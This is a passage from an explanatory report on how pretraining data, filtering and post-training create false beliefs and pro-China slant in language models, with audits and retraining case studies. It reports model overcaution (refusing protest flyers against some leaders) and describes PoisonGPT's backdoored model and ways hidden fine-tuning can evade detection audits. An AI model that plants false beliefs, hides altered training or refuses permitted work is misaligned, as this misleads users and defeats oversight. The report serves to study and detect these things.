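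The rate for the model that had bad examples throughout fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though bad examples were as frequent in its training data as before. The researchers could not explain this. Each condition had only one run, so the 21% could be partly due to chance and is not enough reason for a developer to add bad examples.

### The case for and against filtering

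*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found earlier evidence against filtering. It removed toxic text from two large corpora, and the resulting models wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality instead also made models worse at recognising toxic text and, surprisingly, made them write more of it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the opposite can happen when a developer filters out a subject. They removed medical text and then trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering others. Models that had trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, and did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. (Removing whole documents worked badly here, and the model refused almost as many ordinary questions as medical ones.)

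Their explanation is that the two tasks differ. Toxic writing mostly uses ordinary words that a filtered model has often seen in harmless contexts, so the model has little basis for telling toxic text from harmless text. Medical writing contains words that a filtered model has hardly trained on, so the model only needs to learn to refuse unfamiliar material. Consistent with this, their filtered models could separate medical text from other text but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

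In this respect, the bushfire claim resembles toxicity more than medicine. "Police", "arrested" and "arson" appear in thousands of accurate reports, so a model that never trained on the false posts could not recognise the claim by its vocabulary. This seems to be a reason to keep some of the posts in the training data. A model trained on both the claim and the correction would be better able to answer a reader who pastes in one of the posts and asks whether it is true.

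However, Li and colleagues' method would not transfer to specific false claims. Toxicity is a general quality, and steering can push against its direction. If a model has learned a false claim as fact, a probe for truth may well classify the claim as true, as Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes did for most of their planted claims. Steering the model towards truth would then strengthen the falsehood. Leaving uncorrected false posts in the data is also harmful, since Churina and colleagues' models repeated a falsehood more often as its share of the passages on a topic rose. So the case for keeping bad text is fairly strong for offensive language but weak for a specific false claim, unless the text also makes clear that the claim is false.

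### Filtering knowledge out, and removing it later

Several groups have compared filtering the pretraining data with removing knowledge after pretraining. They wanted to withhold knowledge from people who will try to restore it, such as someone who downloads a model's weights and trains it on material about biological weapons. Preventing a false belief is a different problem, but these studies give the best measurements of how much further training it takes to restore knowledge that was filtered out or removed.

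O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and the unfiltered one later served as the unfiltered model in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their filter worked in up to two stages:

1. A simple word search passed every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious biological words.
2. In the weaker version of the filter, a small classifier reviewed the remaining midtraining documents and let the harmless ones through. The stronger version discarded them all.

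The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on biological text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. They report that fine-tuning can consistently undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

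Filtering did not stop a model from using the missing facts when they were supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Similarly, a newsroom's assistant with no false claim about the bushfires in its weights might still repeat one from a web page it had just retrieved.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A document about a music festival may contain one paragraph about an overdose, and a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole document. The researchers labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model still saw the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

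Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. A model of this size trained with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. Both effects grew with model size. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, a model that had undergone unlearning after ordinary pretraining caught up with the unfiltered baseline using 1/13 as many tokens as the model trained with medical tokens replaced. The unlearned model had performed much worse at the start, but most of the difference vanished almost at once.

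Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which pushed the model away from medical text throughout pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

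| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, suppression during pretraining made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering did. It also did some damage to biology, the nearest subject, though much less than to medicine. But every method eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

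Unlearning did slightly better than document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment but worse in Rathi and Radford's. The two results do not conflict, because Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model already trained on filtered data.

The figure of 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is harder to reconcile with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two studies used models of different sizes, filtered different subjects and ran different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted knowledge as restored once a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one did, but a model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of such papers long before it can answer questions about them. Their own results support this, since the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones at the end of a much longer attack. The smaller figure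 therefore probably understates how many tokens it takes to restore the facts.

### How far this applies to a false claim

In all of these tests, the attacker trains the model on exactly what the developer removed. The newsroom's position is much easier, because its updates would repeat the bushfire claim only by accident. Harmless updates can't revive a claim that never entered the weights. Yoon and colleagues' unlearned names were still in the model, so they came back after a few steps of training on similar questions. This protection against accidental relearning is the clearest advantage of pretraining on chosen data, but the evidence for it comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody has run the test on a false claim.

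The advantage lasts only as long as the data stays clean. If a later update includes the claim, a filtered model can learn it like any other model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* did eventually learn the missing material.

Removing a subject from the training data can also create misinformation. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the answers were correct at most a tenth as often as the baseline's. Some made no sense, but others were fluent and false, such as the warning that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Someone trying to keep a model from helping with weapons research would count such a failure as success, but the newsroom is trying to avoid false answers. If it removed every document on the bushfire arrests, its assistant might invent a number, as Tian and Rizoiu's neutral models did when they guessed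 133.

So the filter would have to remove the false accounts and keep the true ones, which is much harder than removing a subject. Rathi and Radford could train a classifier to spot medical text because it looks different from other text, but a false report and a true one about the same arrests can differ by a single word. If the newsroom already knows a claim is false, it could adapt the token method to hide "183" and "arson arrests" while keeping the rest of an article. Filtering claims that nobody has checked would first require finding out whether they are true.

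### Labelling or rewriting instead of removing

A developer can also keep bad text in the training data and mark it as bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a reward model, a program that rates how well text meets human preferences. In their conditional training, the language model learns which text goes with which score, so it learns to tell bad text from good. When people use the finished model, they ask for the kind of text that scores well.

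This cut undesirable output by up to ten times, both without a prompt and with prompts designed to provoke it, and the models did as well as ordinary ones on later tasks. Korbak and colleagues also found that models that learned from preferences during pretraining satisfied them much better than models that were pretrained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned with feedback. They describe the second route as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it.

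A later account of the same work, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), gives two exceptions among the five training methods compared. Unlikelihood training, which penalises the model for predicting bad tokens, held up better against attempts to provoke toxic answers, and plain filtering did better on a code-writing test. The paper adds that scoring the data takes little compute compared with pretraining, and that other researchers got good results against toxicity by labelling only part of the data.

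Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the content that people would not want a model to produce. But a reward model can score a falsehood correctly only if it can recognise one. A program can judge whether a comment is offensive from the comment itself, whereas the post about 183 arsonists reads like any other local news. The newsroom could label that one claim by hand, but to label the rest of the web it would need a fact-checker that works on trillions of tokens.

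Rewriting avoids the need for a label when the model is in use. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a language model rewrites harmful text into safer text. Under one set of instructions, the model writes a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent covers all the original ideas, explains why some are sensitive, and makes clear that the child should understand them but not copy them. Each statement has to be safe even out of context.

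That last rule would also suit corrections, because an article that repeats the bushfire claim and denies it two sentences later contains a passage that is false on its own. Nobody has tested whether this kind of rewriting works better for false claims than leaving them out.

### Adding the newsroom's own archive

A newsroom that pretrains a model does better to mix its archive into the pretraining data than to save it for fine-tuning. A model that trains on a small archive alone starts to memorise it after a few passes. If the same articles make up a few per cent of a general mixture, the model can go through them dozens of times and still get better at predicting articles it has not seen. It also forgets less of its general knowledge during later fine-tuning, because it has less left to learn. Mixing in the archive helps most with subjects that the web covers poorly. If the archive is very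 small, it is better to add it near the end of pretraining, because the model will memorise articles even in a mixture if it sees them too many times.

This repetition also exposes the model to the archive's mistakes more often. Over thirty passes, it would see three wrong stories about the arrests 90 times. Churina and colleagues first saw a shift with fewer passages than that. Accurate reports elsewhere in the corpus would offset some of the effect, but the newsroom would do better to correct the stories before training on them.

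## Audits of published models: where their slants and errors come from

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which text was in the data because they had put it there. A newsroom that downloads a model has only the finished model, sometimes with its base version, and has to infer the source of a slant or error from the model's answers. The most thorough recent audits measure political slant, not single errors like the bushfire claim. Two of them, both from 2026, seem to disagree about where the slant comes from, with one team tracing it to text in the pretraining data and the other to post-training.

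### State media in the pretraining data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked whether governments that control their press also affect what language models write, with China as their main case. They combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web crawls, for pages that share long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million pages did, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%.

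About 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the copied text. Waight and colleagues suggest that outlets outside China also quote the scripted articles, so a newsroom's own archive could contain some of that text.

The companies behind commercial models do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised text from the state articles. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something close to the other ten. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. These models had probably trained on the articles or copies of them, but the test did not measure how much the articles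 changed their answers.

The team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a published model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about the same subjects and dates, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned each saved checkpoint on the same set of English instructions. GPT-4o compared the answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. After 6,400 scripted articles, it judged the new model's answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China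 a democratic country, while the one trained on other web pages called it an autocratic state.

Like the beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted, this slant came from pretraining text and survived ordinary fine-tuning. The English instructions presumably contained little about Chinese politics, so the last-layer formula would predict much the same result. But the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset the articles, and the articles came last in its pretraining, which Waight and colleagues acknowledge probably gives them extra weight. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer phrase counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

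The slant spread to other languages, most strongly to those whose writing shares tokens with simplified Chinese. The shift was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, and English shifted somewhat. A newsroom that tested only in English might underestimate the slant in other languages.

The team also compared commercial models' answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated so that they could not tell which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the larger models showed a stronger effect (88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5).

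Waight and colleagues then extended the test to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers favoured its government when the prompts were in its own language. Good Authority, a political science site, later published a similar audit of 38 countries using GPT-5.5, with the same pattern. The result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone. These commercial models had also all been through post-training, which alone could have introduced a difference between languages.

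### The same models before and after post-training

If a slant enters during pretraining, the base model should already have it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this by comparing seven published base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the assistants that the same companies made from them. Three of the models came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones.

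Each question described a dispute between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that crossed its border, and the other country claims a navigation error. The model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably, and in a separate question the one that acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' order and roles to cancel any habit of choosing the first answer. They kept the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, as they should if a model really favours one side. The score is

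log P(China) − log P(other country)

so zero is neutral, and a model that gives China a 73% chance scores about +1. The table shows the Chinese companies' models, questioned in English.

| Model | Developer | Base | Assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
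| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's odds went from slightly against China to about 18 to 1 in its favour. The three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates the slant.

Most of the evidence comes from Qwen, the only one of the four models that ended up clearly favoring China. By a simple sign test, a result at least as lopsided as six out of seven would occur by chance one time in eight. The GLM base model had the strongest preference of the four base models, and post-training reduced it. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published GLM "base" may already have had some instruction training. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score rests on almost no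 data.

The scores also depend a good deal on the form of the question. When the researchers asked the assistants to explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, with its final choices almost evenly split, and GLM's went from −0.10 to −2.47. Readers of a news site usually want an explanation rather than a single letter, so the test that asks for one is probably the better guide for a newsroom, and Qwen looks much less slanted in that test.

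Two further tests on Qwen are relevant to managing a slant without retraining. A standing instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. Because Zhaodong is invented, this preference can't come from a factual error about it, so a newsroom could correct every false statement about China and still leave the preference in place.

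### Whether both findings can hold

Both findings can be true, partly because the two teams asked about different things. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders, institutions and political system, which the scripted articles cover. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong because their scenarios had to work for any pair of countries. Pretraining could supply what a model says about subjects that appear often in its data, while post-training sets how it judges a dispute it has never seen.

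Bladon and Bent's own data also provide some support for the pretraining explanation. All seven base models scored higher for China when the scenario was in Chinese than when it was in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 and by 0.32 on average. All seven would shift in the same direction by chance one time in 64. The assistants' shifts were larger on average, but not reliably so (p = 0.66). So a language effect like the one Waight and colleagues describe seems to exist before post-training, though a shift of 0.32 only multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The translation could also explain the shift, because a language model wrote the Chinese scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that wording could have tilted the answers.

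Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have preferences despite their near-neutral scores, because a multiple-choice question may fail to bring them out. Tam saw the opposite pattern in Llama 3.1, where the base model took sides and the assistant was balanced. Post-training can evidently add a slant or hide one, and a test for slant has to suit the model being tested.

In 2025, Itay Itzhak and co-workers separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more directly in an experiment on cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those people make. They first fine-tuned models several times with different random seeds to measure how much the biases varied by chance. Then they swapped the instruction data between base models. Assistants that shared a base model had more similar biases than assistants that shared only their fine-tuning data, so pretraining was the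 main source of the biases.

An older study, by Ryan Steed and co-workers in 2022, suggests the opposite for pretrained models fine-tuned to do a single classification task, such as predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. Reducing stereotypes in the pretrained model before fine-tuning did little to make the classifier fairer, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained its unfairness better than bias in the pretrained model did. But simply rebalancing the fine-tuning data did not help either, so pretraining still had some influence.

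These results are consistent if fine-tuning mostly changes the behaviour its data covers. Data for an occupation classifier directly affects which label each person gets. General instruction data has little to do with how a model weighs options, so the base model's tendencies remain. Nobody outside Alibaba knows what Qwen's post-training data covered, and Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether the preference for China was a goal or a side effect of training for something else.

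### How current models differ

Those audits mostly used small or older models. In October 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) compared the latest Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI, a company that tests language models. Ozerov asked each model hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and scored the free-form answers from −1 to +1. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, supports government authority, or describes the government in ways that are positive from a Western liberal-democratic point of view. The score therefore measures distance from a political viewpoint, so an answer can score zero and still contain errors.

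Chinese models sometimes criticised China. When asked whether the country violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied that it does and listed organisations that have documented the violations. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead, so counting refusals would miss most of their slant.

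Ozerov confirmed the language effect. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the gap was much larger in the Chinese models. Some models also gave more favourable answers when he told them they were running inside a company in mainland China than when he placed the company in the United States. Models may therefore be adapting to what they infer their users expect, which would be a second cause of the slant. If so, part of what Waight and colleagues measured is adaptation to the user, although a model could well have learned what to expect of Chinese readers from the same state articles.

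With yes-or-no questions, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. The Chinese models' lean usually shrank when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents. The lean also appeared outside political conversation. In some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. An editor checking an assistant's facts may miss such a phrase in a caption.

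Governments have also tested Chinese models, but seldom for slant. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a published model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points the model agreed with when answering a set of test questions. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, as high as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, and 7% in English. It showed little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

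That appears to be the most recent government evaluation with a political test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers abilities, security and safeguards, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. A newsroom considering either model would have to run the political questions itself, and should use the downloaded weights rather than the developer's website. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 that way and warns that the developer's online service may give different results.

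Western models also have slants. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, a newsletter article, describes a study for Meta's Oversight Board that compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All were less willing to criticise authoritarian governments than democratic ones. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping and the king of Thailand. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, sometimes refused in the same way. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, attributes this to a safety measure for users in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to prison, and to companies paying too little attention to the problem. If the safety measure is a cause, part of this slant comes from post-training meant to protect people.

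Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that its newer models are less likely to refuse requests unnecessarily, and according to Fortune (2026) it reports a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, and a test of balance in English-language politics might not detect differences between English and Chinese answers.

### Finding a behaviour that nobody disclosed

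All of these audits began with a suspicion that led someone to ask about China. A buyer also needs a way to find behaviour that nobody has mentioned. A House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese models warns that they can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security created PoisonGPT to show how misinformation can be planted in a published model. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The altered model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Checking the publisher's name or comparing the files with the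 originals would have exposed the swap, but neither check detects errors already in the original model.

One way to search without knowing the question is to compare models. Nay Myat Min and co-workers built a tool for this called RAVEN, which appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It puts many rewordings of a question to a model, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the semantic entropy

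H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If six mean one thing and four another, H is about 0.67. RAVEN flags a topic when a model's entropy is low and other models give a different answer, since a model that is both unusually uniform and out of step with the rest may have had special training. The researchers audited five families of models on twelve sensitive topics and found differences specific to one model on nine of them.

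A flag does not show which model is wrong, and models may still be wrong on an unflagged topic. Several models trained on the same Facebook posts could all repeat the bushfire claim, and none would stand out. Entropy could also mislead. Tian and Rizoiu's models varied the number of arrests from answer to answer, so a tool that grouped answers by that number would classify them as having no fixed opinion. The method is therefore better at detecting a stance that one developer added than a falsehood that is widespread on the web.

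Audits can also examine a model's internal activations. Julian Minder and co-workers (2025) compared the activations of narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts, with those of the same models before fine-tuning. They used only the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. The average difference contained information about the subject of the fine-tuning, and when they added it to the activations while the model wrote, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. A newsroom could use this method to learn that someone had fine-tuned a model on, say, arson, without having to guess the topic first.

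This comparison works best when the fine-tuning data isn't mixed with ordinary text. When the researchers mixed in ordinary pretraining text, most of the trace disappeared. Slocum and colleagues' method for planting beliefs also mixes in ordinary web pages, which might hide the trace as a side effect. The comparison also requires the version of the model from before the fine-tuning, and it would not reveal an error from pretraining, because both versions would contain it.

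### Starting from the base model or the assistant

A newsroom adapting a published model usually has to choose between the base model and the post-trained assistant. The assistant is easier to start from because it can already hold a conversation. But Qwen 2.5's preference for China seems to have come from post-training, so a newsroom that started from the Qwen base model might avoid it.

It would then have to do its own post-training, and if it had Qwen's assistant write the example replies, it might put back what it was trying to avoid.

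Starting from the base model does not avoid a slant that came from pretraining, like the one Llama 2 picked up from the state articles. The newsroom can check whether both versions have a fault by giving the base model the opening of a news story to continue and asking the assistant ordinary questions. If only the assistant has the fault, the base model is probably the better start. If both have it, the newsroom has to correct the fault or pick another model. A base model that shows no fault on a handful of prompts may still have one that appears only after post-training teaches it to answer questions, so the newsroom should repeat the tests on the finished assistant.

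This test can't be run when the developer has published only the assistant, as with Qwen 3 32B. The developer's nationality is a poor substitute for the test, since three of the four Chinese assistants in Bladon and Bent's forced-choice test ended near neutral or slightly against China.

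## Released models retrained to remove an inherited slant

Several companies have taken a published Chinese model, trained it to answer questions it used to avoid, and released the result. These projects are close to the newsroom's plan because nobody planted the slant for an experiment. However, the measurements are weaker than in the experiments because the company that retrained the model usually also wrote the test.

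### R1 1776

In February 2025, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a retrained version of the reasoning model R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. eWeek reported that Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship.

According to the *R1 1776* entry in the directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that R1 censored, collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and post-trained the model on them. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the training data had to include sound reasoning as well as sound answers.

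If the prompts were spread evenly, each topic had about 130. Slocum and colleagues needed at least 2,000 documents before a model began to adopt one new claim. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, but 130 prompts seem more likely to get R1 to state facts it already had from pretraining than to teach it new ones.

To test the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to *R1 1776*, the documentation published with the weights, human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This measures candour, so a model that spoke freely about the Tiananmen killings but got the date wrong would pass.

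Perplexity also checked that the model could still reason. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a newsletter article, compares it with the original R1 on four benchmarks: MMLU, a reading test called DROP, and two sets of mathematics problems. These are reasonable checks for damage, but they can't show whether the model's answers about censored subjects are true. MMLU also failed to detect the falsehood about the spleen that Tian and Rizoiu planted.

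Can Rager and co-workers ran an independent test in 2025 on a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. Their tool searches for forbidden topics by writing the first words of a model's reply and letting the model continue. The retrained model did well in this test. They then quantised it, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and the search found refusals that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line. Quantising adds no training text, so the simplest explanation is that the old refusals were still in the weights and small rounding errors brought some of them back. A newsroom with a modest budget would very likely quantise its model, so it should test the quantised version.

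Other attempts have had mixed results. In March 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reported on firms that offered DeepSeek's models abroad. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, some of these firms tried to remove the bias and failed, while others did not try. In a later study the group tested models from ten companies, including models developers had built on top of Chinese ones. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* quotes its conclusion that none was completely free of official guidance, a standard that a model could fail with a single answer.

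One of the derived models was a chatbot for Ugandan languages, fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen-3. It repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Text for teaching a model local languages would contain little about Chinese politics, and the last-layer formula predicts that training on such text leaves the slant unchanged. The softer treatment of Uganda's government is more surprising, and may mean that the model had learned a general deference to governments as well as particular answers about China.

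### Arete-27B

In November 2026 Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, released Arete-27B. The lab's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes it as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, post-trained to reinforce Western values. The lab measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories of values and published the weights, the test and the training data.

Retraining cut the share of answers containing propaganda from 22% to 1%, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. With one answer per prompt, that is a drop from about 177 answers to about eight. The lower rate put Arete level with the Western models that Nous tested. The lab also reported that the model kept its ability to carry out tasks as an agent. The training used about 52.8 million tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 112,000 times as much text.

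Nous concludes that the slant is "applied late" and "applied thin," and that about fifty million tokens of well-chosen training remove it without disturbing anything underneath. If Alibaba added the slant at the end of training with little data, then little data should be enough to undo it.

Some evidence suggests that the slant came late in training. In the disputes Bladon and Bent tested, Qwen 2.5's preference for China appeared only after post-training. But an experimenter who tried the published base version of Qwen3.5 9B in 2026 found that it already gave many censored answers. This may not show that the censorship came from pretraining, because the model was also unusually likely to identify itself as Qwen, which suggests that it had already had some assistant-style training.

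Easy retraining doesn't show where the slant came from either. The last-layer formula doesn't include when or how often a model learned the old answer, so retraining could remove a slant learned from millions of web pages as fast as one learned from a few thousand example conversations.

If retraining on 52.8 million tokens changed nothing underneath, as claimed, that is good for the model's general ability, but the retraining may have suppressed the slant without erasing it, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments. A relearning test would help settle this, but Cybernews doesn't mention one. Nous published the weights, so anybody could run one by fine-tuning Arete on ordinary material, quantising it, and testing it on the 803 prompts again.

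The documentation for the *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* adapter describes a much smaller attempt on the same Chinese model, using DPO training on 492 pairs of answers. The adapted model passed only 19 of 29 test items, and its answers about Tiananmen stayed censored. A Qwen3.6 model trained the same way had passed 18 out of 18. The developer concluded that the suppression in Qwen3.8 was targeted and resistant to training, and that removing it would take something stronger.

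This is one person's small test, and it does not necessarily conflict with Nous's result. Even at a thousand tokens a pair, 492 pairs come to about half a million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what Nous used. A slant can persist after training on a few hundred examples and still be removed by training on fifty million tokens. The newsroom's "few thousand corrections" would fall between the two. According to the same documentation, some software for running models reuses its earlier processing of an identical prompt, so a tester who switches an adapter on and asks the same question again may see no change when there is one.

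Nous wrote both the training data and the test, and chose which Western models to compare with. If the training examples resemble the test questions, Arete could have the same advantage as the models trained on good examples in *Alignment Pretraining*. A score on a test written by someone else, such as Ozerov's questions about China, would be more convincing.

The headline propaganda score also measures only part of what a newsroom needs, because an answer can contain no propaganda and still be wrong or say very little. The score would also miss some of the behaviour that originally worried Nous. The lab cites studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the work appeared to be for an American organisation, and questions about values would not show whether retraining had changed that.

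### Distillation that did not carry the censorship over

A developer can also distill a Chinese model, which means training a new "student" model on its outputs. Semafor reported in July 2026 that CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds AI models for regulated industries, had done this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, expecting the student to pick up some of the censorship. When asked about the detention of Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence that the camps existed. The student answered that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

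The test used 152 pairs of similar prompts, one about China and one that did not mention it. The pairs let the researchers tell censorship about China from general caution, which makes this a better design than a list of China questions alone. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers, and using four judges made it less likely that one model's blind spot would skew the results.

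But the study covers only one teacher and one student, and it does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. By contrast, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs showed signs of the same censorship when Rager and co-workers tested it.

### How a trait can pass through harmless text

CTGT had expected transfer because of subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and co-workers described in 2025. They made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers with no visible connection to owls. After discarding anything that was not a plain list, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the model trained on the lists had a different base model from the one that wrote them.

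A short derivation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that training the teacher shifts its weights by a small amount Δ. For any prompt x, let J(x) be the table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's output on x then changes by about J(x)Δ. A student that learns to copy this output takes a step in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's shift is

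Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = |J(x)Δ|²

which is a squared length and so can never be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, copying the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was, as long as the changes are small.

A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both start at zero. The model's output on number lists is a + b, and its tendency to claim 183 arson arrests is b. The teacher learns the bushfire claim, which raises its b to 1, so its output on number lists also rises from 0 to 1. The student also starts with both weights at zero and trains only on the teacher's number lists. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each to 0.5, where a + b = 1. The student now has half the teacher's tendency to repeat the claim, although it trained on no text about fires.

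In a model from another family, the claim might depend on a third weight, or on b with the sign reversed. The same number lists would then have no effect on the claim, or would weaken it. If CTGT's student was not built on a DeepSeek model, this theory would predict its result.

### Traits that pass between unrelated models

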